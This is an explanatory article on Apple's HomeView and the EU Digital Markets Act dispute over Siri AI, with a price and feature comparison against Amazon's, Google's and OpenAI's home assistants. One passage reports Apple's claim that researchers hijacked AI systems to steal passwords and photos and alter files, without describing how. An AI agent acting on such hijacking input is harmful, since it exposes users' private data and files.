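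Under Article 6(7), OpenAI could ask for ChatGPT to have equivalent access to those features once Apple's own assistant can use them. Ordinary iPhone apps can't search a user's messages, so Apple would have to build a way for them to do it. It would also have to let ChatGPT carry out tasks in other companies' apps.

This is an inference from the general rule, because the Commission has not issued a decision on Siri AI, but its treatment of Google supports it. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. In April it proposed that those rivals should be able to send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. Siri AI performs similar tasks, so by June Apple had a fairly good idea of what the Commission would want.

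### Why the dispute affects HomeView

The most likely link between HomeView and the DMA is technical. HomeView gets personal context from a paired iPhone or iPad, and Siri AI, which supplies it, isn't available on those devices in the EU. The Apple Watch's software isn't a designated platform either, but Apple similarly withheld Siri AI from European watches because they need a paired iPhone that has it.

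There may also be a legal link. Article 6(7) covers features that a gatekeeper makes available to its own hardware as well as its services. If a European iPhone passed information from someone's messages to HomeView, Amazon could ask for the same connection for its Echo Show. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* already deal with how the iPhone connects to other companies' devices. Apple's notice doesn't mention this possibility, so this is only a guess about what the company's lawyers might fear.

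Neither link required Apple to keep the whole device out of the EU. In the launch countries, Apple sells HomeView to people whose iPhones are too old for personal answers. It could have offered EU buyers much the same product, or one with the old Siri, as it does with the HomePod mini 2 in Ireland.

The German blogger alexolma (2026), in *Welcome Apple HomeView*, thought that Apple was right not to sell a heavily reduced version, but that it had caused the problem itself by choosing a software architecture that amounts to a sales ban on its own hardware. That is a fair summary, although "ban" makes a commercial choice sound like a technical necessity.

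### Apple's objections

Apple explained the delay in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), published on 8 June, the day it announced Siri AI. Apple said that under the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law, it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU.

Apple's main worry is that an outside assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". Apple pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to alter files permanently.

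The danger is real, but Siri AI is exposed to the same kind of attack, so Apple's argument depends on rivals being less careful than Apple. Some surely would be, and a user who taps "allow" once may not understand how much access they have granted. But the Mac weakens the argument, because people can already install AI agents on it that read their files and operate other programs, and Apple offers Siri AI to Europeans alongside those agents. Apple could reply that a phone holds more private information and that many more people would be at risk.

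Apple said it had offered the Commission a compromise called Trusted System Agent, intermediary software that would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple didn't explain in its statement how the software would work. Presumably a rival assistant would send its request to Apple's software, which would check it before fetching any data or acting in an app. This could block dangerous requests, but it would also let Apple control what rival assistants could do.

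Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to the statement, the European Commission rejected this proposal and accepted none of Apple's others.

### The Commission's reply

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's alone", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. He said Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's own privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, which he called "not an option".

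The Commission later gave a fuller answer in its Q&A. It says the DMA does not prohibit Apple from introducing a product, but requires it to give other companies features equivalent to those its own products use. The Commission accepts that Apple made contact, but says the company never made a concrete proposal that would comply with the law. It also argues that an exemption could have strengthened Apple's position in the young market for AI assistants, which is the kind of harm the DMA is meant to prevent.

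Apple and the Commission are probably describing the same offer. Apple calls it a gradual introduction, while the Commission considers it an exemption because Siri AI would have had access that its rivals lacked. If Apple had launched in September 2026, the 18 months would have run until about March 2028, a long head start in a field where the leading models change every few months. But ChatGPT was already hugely popular before Siri AI existed, so it is not obvious that Apple would have shut rivals out of the market.

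The Commission has good grounds for saying that the law doesn't ban Siri AI, but its phrase "Apple's alone" leaves out that it rejected the terms on which Apple was willing to launch. Apple's phrase "nearly unlimited access" is also hard to accept as it stands, since the law allows security measures and the Commission mentions user consent. Apple and the Commission seem to disagree mainly about which safeguards are proportionate and whether they must be ready at launch.

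Outsiders can't settle that question because they haven't seen the proposals. Someone requested the correspondence and meeting minutes about Trusted System Agent under the EU's access-to-documents law, but the Commission's competition department refused, according to the request page, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"*. The amount of contact is also unclear. Apple described several months of rejected proposals, while Regnier confirmed only "a few contacts", as quoted in the Pixel Envy post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

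### Critics of both sides

In September 2025, before it had a Siri AI to withhold, Apple asked the EU to repeal the DMA, complaining that the rules delayed features such as live translation on AirPods, Fortune (2025) reports. Regnier replied that the Commission had "absolutely no intention" of doing so. Apple's security concerns may still be valid, but its opposition to the law gives it a reason to let European customers experience the law's drawbacks.

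Hart (2026), in The Verge's *Apple wants Europe to blink*, concluded that Apple was appealing to public opinion. Apple had taken the unusual step of explaining in its June keynote why Europeans would not get Siri AI. The article also quotes a criticism that compares Apple's way of protecting users to a Jenga tower that "risks collapsing when interoperability is introduced". On this view, Apple's security depends too heavily on Apple controlling everything. The comparison is a little unfair, since Apple has spent years isolating apps from one another, but it identifies a real difficulty. Apple built Siri AI's access to messages and apps for one trusted assistant, and opening that access to many others is a different engineering problem.

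mobiFlip argues that Apple had other options, such as releasing Siri AI in Europe without some of its extras, as Google does with Gemini. In principle, Apple could have offered European iPhone users an assistant that answers general questions and doesn't touch their messages or apps. Rivals' apps can do that already, so there would have been little new access for them to claim. But it would have left out most of what distinguishes Siri AI from ChatGPT.

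The law also has critics. Markeviciute (2026), writing for EU Tech Loop with Euronews, said the delay had turned the DMA from a "Brussels bubble debate" into a consumer issue. More and more technology companies are delaying or withholding features in the EU, and Markeviciute asked what measurable benefits consumers and founders get in return.

The Commission cites a report by Mozilla that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA forced Apple to show people a choice of browsers. Firefox probably started from a small share, and choosing a browser is much less risky than giving an assistant access to one's messages. Still, the example shows how a rival can gain when Apple has to open its system.

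No company has yet gained in this way from the Siri AI dispute. The DMA entitles rivals to use the same features as Apple's own products, so while Siri AI is unavailable on European iPhones, rivals cannot claim equivalent access. Europeans who would prefer to use ChatGPT for personal requests on an iPhone are therefore no better off than those who want Siri AI.

### From June to December

Relations seemed to improve briefly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, met Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, at the end of June. A Commission spokesperson called the talks "constructive", according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*.

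They produced no visible agreement. MacRumors (2026) reported that an official contrasted Apple with Google, whose changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply. That process gives Google detailed instructions, which other companies can comment on. The Commission's Q&A describes two sets of proceedings on AI agents and services, both concerning Google.

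In August the argument continued in the Commission's Q&A and a very critical post by Gruber. Lefebvre (2026) tried to clarify the two accounts for French readers in *Siri AI en Europe* and found that Apple still had no clear timetable. In September Apple released iOS 27 without Siri AI for European iPhones.

Apple's tone had softened by 13 October. In June, Federighi had accused the regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively", but Apple said in the HomeView notice that it was "working constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path forward". Apple repeated that sentence when HomeView went on sale a month later. The change may reflect real progress, or Apple may just have wanted to sound reasonable while launching a product.

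By early December neither side had announced a settlement or a release date, and no court had ruled on whose reading of the law is correct. Apple's decision to keep Siri AI off European iPhones makes a ruling less likely, because without a launch the Commission has nothing to penalise, and so Apple has no fine to challenge. The law also does not seem to let the Commission force a release, since it describes the decision to launch a product as the gatekeeper's alone.

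Apple could end the dispute by building an interface that the Commission accepts, or the Commission could open specification proceedings like Google's, which have a six-month deadline and end in binding measures. Apple might still decide not to launch on those terms. If Siri AI reaches European iPhones, HomeView will probably follow, at least in Ireland, because Apple has given no other reason for withholding it.

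### What people in the EU can buy

HomeView is the only one of the three devices announced on 13 October that Apple's notice excludes from the EU. The HomePod mini 2 is sold in Ireland, but Apple's plans for Siri AI on the speaker don't yet include the EU.

It is less clear whether the new Apple TV 4K will have Siri AI in the EU. Its software is not on the Irish site's list of systems without Siri AI, and it is not a designated platform, so Apple has no obvious reason under the DMA to remove the assistant. But in its June statement, Apple promised Europeans Siri AI only on the Mac and Vision Pro. Even if the Apple TV answers general questions in the EU, requests that need someone's messages should fail, because they depend on an iPhone with Siri AI. People buying the Apple TV mainly for its assistant may want to check what Apple promises in their country first.

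In November, HomeView had no release date in Germany and no price in euros (Schock, 2026, *Apple HomeView startet am 13. November*). Germans could import one, but Thesis9 advises against it because the main features may not work with a European iPhone and it is unclear whether the warranty would apply. The touchscreen and speaker might work well enough, but the device would still be an expensive kitchen display.

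Apple said in a June statement that European app developers would be unable to test Siri AI features for their apps on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch while in the EU. They can do some of this testing on a Mac, but their apps may support Siri AI later or less reliably than American ones, including for customers in countries where it is available.

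## Competition with Amazon, Google and OpenAI

By the time Apple released HomeView, Amazon and Google had each spent more than a year replacing their old home assistants with ones built on large language models. Amazon's new assistant is Alexa+, and Google's is Gemini for Home. Both companies sell cheaper displays than Apple. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, plans to release a speaker in 2027.

### Alexa+

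Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 at $19.99 a month, but included it in Prime, its delivery and video membership, which then cost $14.99 a month. Alexa+ alone therefore cost more than a membership that included it, so the separate price mainly made Prime look generous. The first users got access that spring, and Amazon opened the assistant to everyone in the United States in February 2026.

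Amazon released new hardware for Alexa+ in autumn 2025, including a fourth-generation Echo Show 8 and a speaker called the Echo Dot Max. Amazon also launched premium tablets in the week before Apple announced HomeView, according to The Straits Times.

It is hard to tell how many households use Alexa+. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reports more than 400 million users in a year, but that figure is for the assistant in Amazon's online store. It presumably includes people who used the assistant on their phones and have never owned an Echo.

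The article reports that Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient". This is evidence that Amazon wants people to shop through its own assistant, Alexa, and an Echo in the kitchen gives them one more way to do it.

### Gemini for Home and the ageing Nest Hub

Google began moving its speakers and displays to Gemini for Home in October 2025. It showed the new Google Home Speaker that month but did not sell it until the following summer. The speaker's price is $99.99, with six months of the Google Home Premium subscription for early buyers (Kerns, 2026, *Google's new Gemini-powered smart speaker is finally available for pre-order*).

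Davies (2026) points out in *The new Google Home Speaker will finally replace the Next Audio* that most of the speaker's Gemini-powered tools require the subscription. One of these tools is Gemini Live, a mode for longer spoken conversations. Google priced the standard plan at $10 a month or $100 a year when it introduced Home Premium in 2025.

Google has done less for its displays. On the day Apple announced HomeView, Schoon (2026) asked in *Hey Google, where is the next Nest Hub?* why Google had not released a new display in five years. Google released its first model, the Google Home Hub, in 2018, followed by the larger Nest Hub Max and a second-generation Nest Hub. In July, *Google smart home hub leak reveals larger screen and built-in camera* (Wilmot, 2026) described a possible successor, but Google had not announced it when HomeView appeared.

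Google is nevertheless pushing owners of the old displays towards the new assistant. *Google sets hard deadline for the Nest app and smart display Assistant* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google will retire its separate Nest app and the old Google Assistant on displays. The move to a single app starts in January 2027.

Two days after Apple announced HomeView, Google was preparing new features for its older speakers. *Google sees Apple coming and is bringing new features* (Hall, 2026) presented them as a response to Apple. The timing fits, but Google must have started on them before the announcement, because a company can't write and test such features in two days. In late November, Google made at least 19 more changes to cameras, lighting, thermostats, Gemini Live and spoken commands, according to *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026).

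### Faults after the change of assistant

Amazon found before Apple that a more capable assistant can be worse at simple tasks. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who later reviewed HomeView for The Verge, wrote in December 2025 that Alexa+ no longer ran her coffee machine's routine reliably and gave her a different explanation almost every time.

Her experience illustrates a general difficulty with these assistants, which is that a language model may respond to the same words with different actions. With fixed intents, a routine that worked once usually kept working. Developers can reduce this inconsistency by sending routine commands down a fixed path, but the assistant must then identify which requests are routine.

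Google's release notes and the coverage of them also suggest problems. The Google blog post *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) promised faster Gemini performance in November, a year after the changeover began. Google also fixed lagging cameras that month, according to *Google's latest Home update fixes Nest camera headaches and upgrades Gemini* (Bonggolto, 2026). *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* (Morgan, 2026) describes a fix for a "big problem" with the five-month-old Google Home Speaker.

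Some faults did not come from the language models. Bhutani complains that Nest speakers dropped out for years, long before Gemini. A lagging camera may also be unrelated to the assistant.

Amazon and Google kept their customers through a rough changeover, partly because those customers already had many Echo and Nest products at home. Apple has fewer home customers to lose, but new buyers can still return the device if a timer fails in the first week. Apple's long wait also gave it time to learn from its rivals' mistakes, but the early complaints about HomeView suggest that it did not learn enough.

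### OpenAI's planned speaker

OpenAI entered the hardware business in 2025 by agreeing to buy io, a start-up founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) traces the speaker to that deal.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's device comes from unnamed sources. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a speaker and a lamp and was considering glasses. The speaker would have a camera and learn about its users and their surroundings, according to MacRumors' summary of the report, *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

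*OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarises further details that Bloomberg reported in July. Bloomberg described the device as a speaker without a screen that people can move around the home, and as a physical form of ChatGPT. It may use personal data to offer help before anyone asks. OpenAI planned to unveil it in 2026 and sell it in 2027, though the dates could change.

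By August, Bloomberg was describing OpenAI's device as doughnut-shaped and about the size of a puck, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* The article also mentions a legal dispute between OpenAI and Apple. In *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400*, Washenko (2026) calls the reported price ambitiously high. It is at least as much as Apple charges for a device with a screen.

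OpenAI would start with an assistant that hundreds of millions of people already use. It has no established system for controlling lights and locks, but Matter could help, since any company can build a controller for it. OpenAI would also lack Apple's direct access to the messages and calendar on an iPhone. This problem is harder to solve, because Apple decides what an outside device can read from an iPhone, and few laws outside the European Union require it to share.

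A camera that learns about the people around it would also raise the same privacy questions as HomeView. Those questions would be more serious if OpenAI processed the images on its servers, but the reports don't establish whether it would.

### HomeView, the Echo Show 8 and the Nest Hub

In *Is Apple's HomeView better than the Amazon Echo Show 8?*, Wilmot (2026) tested HomeView and called it unlike anything else on sale, but chose the fourth-generation Echo Show 8 as its closest competitor. Google's nearest product by size is the second-generation Nest Hub, which dates from 2021. The prices below are the US list prices that Reuters reported on 13 October 2026. Shops often discount Amazon's and Google's devices, especially before Christmas, so the actual price gap is often wider.

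| | HomeView | Echo Show 8 | Nest Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $299 | $199.99 | $99.99 |
| Screen | 7 inches, square | 8.7 inches, wide | 7 inches, wide |
| Camera | 12 megapixels | 13 megapixels | None |
| New assistant | Siri AI | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home |
| Paid plan for the assistant | None | Prime or a separate Alexa+ plan | Home Premium for some features |
| How it recognises people | Face and voice, plus a recent iPhone or iPad | Face and voice | Voice |
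| Wireless standards for accessories | HomeKit, Matter and Thread | Matter, Thread and Zigbee | Matter and Thread |

Amazon's price has risen. It launched this Echo Show 8 in 2025 at $179.99, which was $20 less than Reuters found a year later.

HomeView's square screen explains some of the complaints about video on the device. The display is just under 5 inches wide, so a widescreen film fills only a band across the middle. The same film is about 7.5 inches wide on the Echo Show 8 and covers more than twice the area. The square wastes less space when it shows a clock, a recipe or a row of light switches.

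Amazon uses some of the Echo Show's larger screen for advertising. Bhutani finds the device hard to recommend because so much of the display serves as a "digital billboard". The absence of advertising on the HomeView is one of the better reasons to pay Apple's extra $100.

The assistants also draw on different personal data. Siri AI can search the messages, photos and apps on a user's iPhone without the user having to share them first. Alexa+ relies on people's Amazon purchases and on what they link or give to Amazon, such as a calendar, a forwarded email or a food preference. Google already holds the email and calendars of people who use Gmail and Google Calendar, so it has the most data to draw on in households that use Android phones.

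Apple has the strictest privacy design of the three. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that let some Echo owners keep their recordings at home, and since then it has sent all spoken Echo requests to its cloud. HomeView also sends some requests to servers, but Private Cloud Compute protects them.

An Echo or a Nest Hub will often do more than HomeView for family members with older phones. Either one can read them their own calendar after a voice match, whereas HomeView also checks for a recent iPhone or iPad.

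The choice of lamps and locks is less important than it was before the Matter smart-home standard, but Amazon still has an advantage with older accessories. Its display has a radio for Zigbee, a wireless standard that many smart bulbs use, so it can control some of them without a separate bridge. Households with a Ring doorbell or a Nest camera also have a good reason to stay with Amazon or Google, because those devices don't normally work with Siri.

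### A kitchen display and two bedroom speakers

The price difference is larger for a family that wants an assistant in three rooms. Apple's set is a HomeView and two HomePod mini 2s. The closest Amazon set is an Echo Show 8 and two Echo Dot Max speakers, which launched at $99.99 each. Google's closest set is a Nest Hub and two Google Home Speakers.

These totals cover three years and exclude tax. Subscription costs are based on 2025 US annual prices of $139 for Prime and $100 for the standard Home Premium plan.

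| Choice | Hardware | Three years' subscription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $597 | $0 | $597 |
| Amazon, for a household that already has Prime | $400 | No extra cost | $400 |
| Amazon, for a household that joins Prime | $400 | $417 | $817 |
| Google without Home Premium | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Google with Home Premium | $300 | $300 | $600 |

Apple's set costs almost twice as much as Google's upfront, but about the same once a family has paid for three years of Google's Home Premium subscription. A family that already pays for Prime would spend nearly $200 less on Amazon's Echo set than on Apple's, while one that joined Prime only for Alexa+ would spend $220 more. Paying for Alexa+ separately at $19.99 a month would cost even more, bringing the total to about $1,120 over three years.

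The comparison understates what Apple's set would cost some families. A family without a recent enough iPhone or iPad would have to buy one to get personal answers, and a new iPhone can cost more than the whole set. The two bedroom speakers in Apple's set also still lacked Siri AI in early December, while Google's had Gemini from the start.

Amazon Prime also includes deliveries and video, and Google Home Premium includes recordings from Google's security cameras. Apple customers need a paid iCloud+ plan for camera recordings. For someone who wants those services anyway, the full subscription price overstates the cost of the assistant.

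Switching to two ordinary Echo Dots, which Amazon has sold for about $50 each, would cut the price of the Amazon set by $100. Apple sells no new speaker for less than $149.

### Shares and installed numbers

AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView vs Amazon Echo Show 8* describes Amazon as dominating the market but gives no figure. MIT Technology Review reported a 70 percent share, but that figure dates from around the time of the first HomePod and is too old to describe the market HomeView entered.

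Even recent market share figures would need careful reading. Ranking companies by quarterly shipments can give a different order from ranking them by speakers in use, because people keep a speaker for years. Worldwide figures also include Chinese companies such as Xiaomi, which matter little to a buyer in the United States.

Amazon said in February 2025 that there were more than 600 million Alexa devices. Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, but most of those are phones, tablets and computers, and it does not give a number for HomePods. Apple's larger total therefore does not put it ahead in the home, though it gives a rough idea of how many customers Apple could sell a HomeView to.

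### Why Apple wants a larger home business

Herrera reports that revenue from Apple's segment for home products, watches and headphones fell 4 percent in fiscal 2025, to about $35.7 billion. That was less than 9 percent of Apple's total revenue of about $416 billion.

HomeView alone is unlikely to change the segment's sales much. They fell by about $1.3 billion in 2025, and Apple would have to sell roughly 4.4 million HomeViews at $299 to make that up, even if it received the full price of each. Selling a million would add less than 1 percent to the segment's sales. Apple's results for October to December 2026 will be the first to include HomeView, because the company's fiscal year ends in September.

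According to The Straits Times, investors are watching Apple's hardware sales more closely for growth because its services revenue has come under regulatory pressure. That revenue includes App Store commissions and Google's payments to be the default search engine in Safari, both of which courts or regulators have challenged.

New hardware is a poor substitute for this income. In fiscal 2025 Apple kept about 75 cents of each dollar of services revenue after direct costs, but only about 37 cents from products. It would need about two dollars of extra product sales to replace the gross profit on one lost dollar of services. HomeView's margin is not public, but it could easily be lower than Apple's product average because HomeView is a first-generation product with an unusual hinge and a large speaker.

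The indirect benefits may be worth more. Herrera writes that the home products could help lock in Apple's customers and improve the assistant. A family with HomeView in the kitchen and HomePods upstairs has a strong reason to buy another iPhone. The benefit for the assistant is less certain. Herrera describes how devices around the home could let AI gather "vast amounts of context", but Apple has promised that it won't be able to access most of that context, so the data can help the user but gives Apple little to learn from.

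Amazon can afford to earn less on a display. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which includes Kindle and Ring as well as Echo, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon had hoped to earn the money back when people used the devices to shop.

Amazon's other businesses can cover losses on its speakers. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the third quarter, of which its cloud division earned $17.8 billion, or 63 percent. But Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated over the previous 12 months, mainly because of its investment in AI, and that could make it less willing to subsidise speakers. The higher price of the Echo Show 8 is consistent with this, although more expensive memory chips could also explain it.

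Google earns most of its money from advertising, and Home Premium gives it a regular income from homes that already have its devices. This may be why it has let the Nest Hub age. An owner who pays $100 a year for features on an old display is more profitable than one who buys a new display for $99.99 and doesn't subscribe.

### Whether old speakers need replacing

Mohit Agrawal, research director at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, gave Herrera the most optimistic case for Apple. He argued that most smart speakers and hubs in homes are low-cost devices that "can't run AI at the edge" (on the device itself) and are therefore "ripe for replacement". He considered the upgrade cycle "wide open" because Amazon and Google had only just begun to renew their hardware.

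Agrawal is right about the hardware, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a speaker can send requests to a server instead of running the model itself, as Echo speakers have done since 2014. In January 2026, Amazon said that 97 percent of the devices it had sold could support Alexa+. If that applies to all 600 million devices, only about 18 million would need replacing.

Google is doing much the same. Morgan (2026) reports in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* that the conversation mode is coming to first-generation Google Home speakers and displays, though with a catch. The original speaker went on sale in 2016.

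Apple's own range also weakens the argument, because the new HomePod mini 2 can't run Siri AI by itself either.

Better reasons to expect replacements are that old touchscreens become slow and that a display without a camera can't make video calls or recognise a face. Among HomeView's reviewers, Snell replaced his Google display, but Tong saw little reason to add another display.

Agrawal's remark about timing applies better to Google than to Amazon, which had already updated its main displays in 2025. Nest Hub owners had no newer Google model to buy when HomeView went on sale. If the display leaked in July arrives in 2027, Apple will have had perhaps a year to win them over, though it could not deliver the table version promptly in the first weeks.

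Price also limits the opportunity. Many of the devices Agrawal has in mind were cheap enough to buy on impulse or receive as a gift. Their owners may want a better assistant, but they won't necessarily spend $299 on one when a free update brings Alexa+ or Gemini to the speaker they have.

### Partners instead of acquisitions

Google bought the thermostat maker Nest for $3.2 billion in 2014, and Amazon bought the doorbell maker Ring in 2018. Apple is instead working with LG and Schneider Electric. Agrawal said this means Apple can quickly cover the home "from the front door to the thermostat" while controlling the experience through Siri and the Home app.

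The strategy is cheaper than buying a company, and Apple didn't have to build factories or an installation business. It has been slower so far, since some of the accessories are not due until early 2027, when Amazon will have owned Ring for nearly nine years.

Apple could also have relied on Matter and left accessories to any company that wanted to make them. A named collection spares shoppers some research by offering a few products that should work together, and it gives Apple some influence over how the products look and how owners set them up. However, the accessories are expensive, so owners may be slow to add them to their homes even if the partnership quickly expands the range.

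Ben Wood, co-founder of the research firm CCS Insight, told Reuters he found the partnership interesting because Apple usually likes "full control of the hardware it sells". After looking more closely, he thought the companies had collaborated very deeply to meet Apple customers' expectations. LG's description of joint design supports his view.

Joint design gives Apple less control over later decisions than ownership would. Amazon, which owns Ring, can decide how long to support an old doorbell and what to charge for recordings. LG has its own home platform, and its interests may differ from Apple's once the products are installed. If LG stopped updating a lock, Apple could stop selling it but would have to persuade LG to fix the software. The contracts may cover this, but their terms are not public.

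How Apple shares revenue with its partners is unknown, so an $800 doorbell, lock and thermostat may add far less to its home business than the price suggests. That would matter little if Apple mainly wants the accessories to make it harder for customers to leave HomeView and the iPhone.

### Whether AI can sell the devices

Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, warned that AI alone would not persuade households to buy more devices, but he also saw a considerable opportunity in Apple's "vast installed base". He told Reuters that adoption would depend on reliability, trust and ease of use.

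HomeView's potential audience is smaller than Apple's installed base of 2.5 billion devices. Its best features need a recent iPhone or iPad, and one person often owns several of the devices Apple counts. The launch is also limited to seven countries and excludes the EU. The audience is still very large, and many of these people already use Siri AI on their phones.

Apple starts ahead of Amazon on trust because of its privacy design and lack of advertising. It is not ahead on reliability, judging by HomeView's first three weeks, and Prospero thought Siri was weaker than Alexa+ when he tested them side by side. HomeView's record on ease of use is mixed. Reviewers liked the hardware and setup, but the phone requirement makes the device harder than an Echo to explain to a grandparent.

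Amazon's pricing also supports Pescatore's view. If many households had been eager to pay $19.99 a month for a better Alexa, Amazon would have had little reason to give it to Prime members at no extra cost. Google charges for its most advanced features, but the same plan includes security camera recordings, which people were already paying for before Gemini arrived.

Anshel Sag of Moor Insights & Strategy takes a longer view than Agrawal or Pescatore. He told Herrera that Apple was "rebooting their entire approach to home" and that this was "just the first phase". On that view, weak early sales would not be a failure, since Apple can keep improving Siri AI on the HomeViews it has already sold. But Amazon and Google can also improve their assistants on hundreds of millions of devices that people bought years ago.
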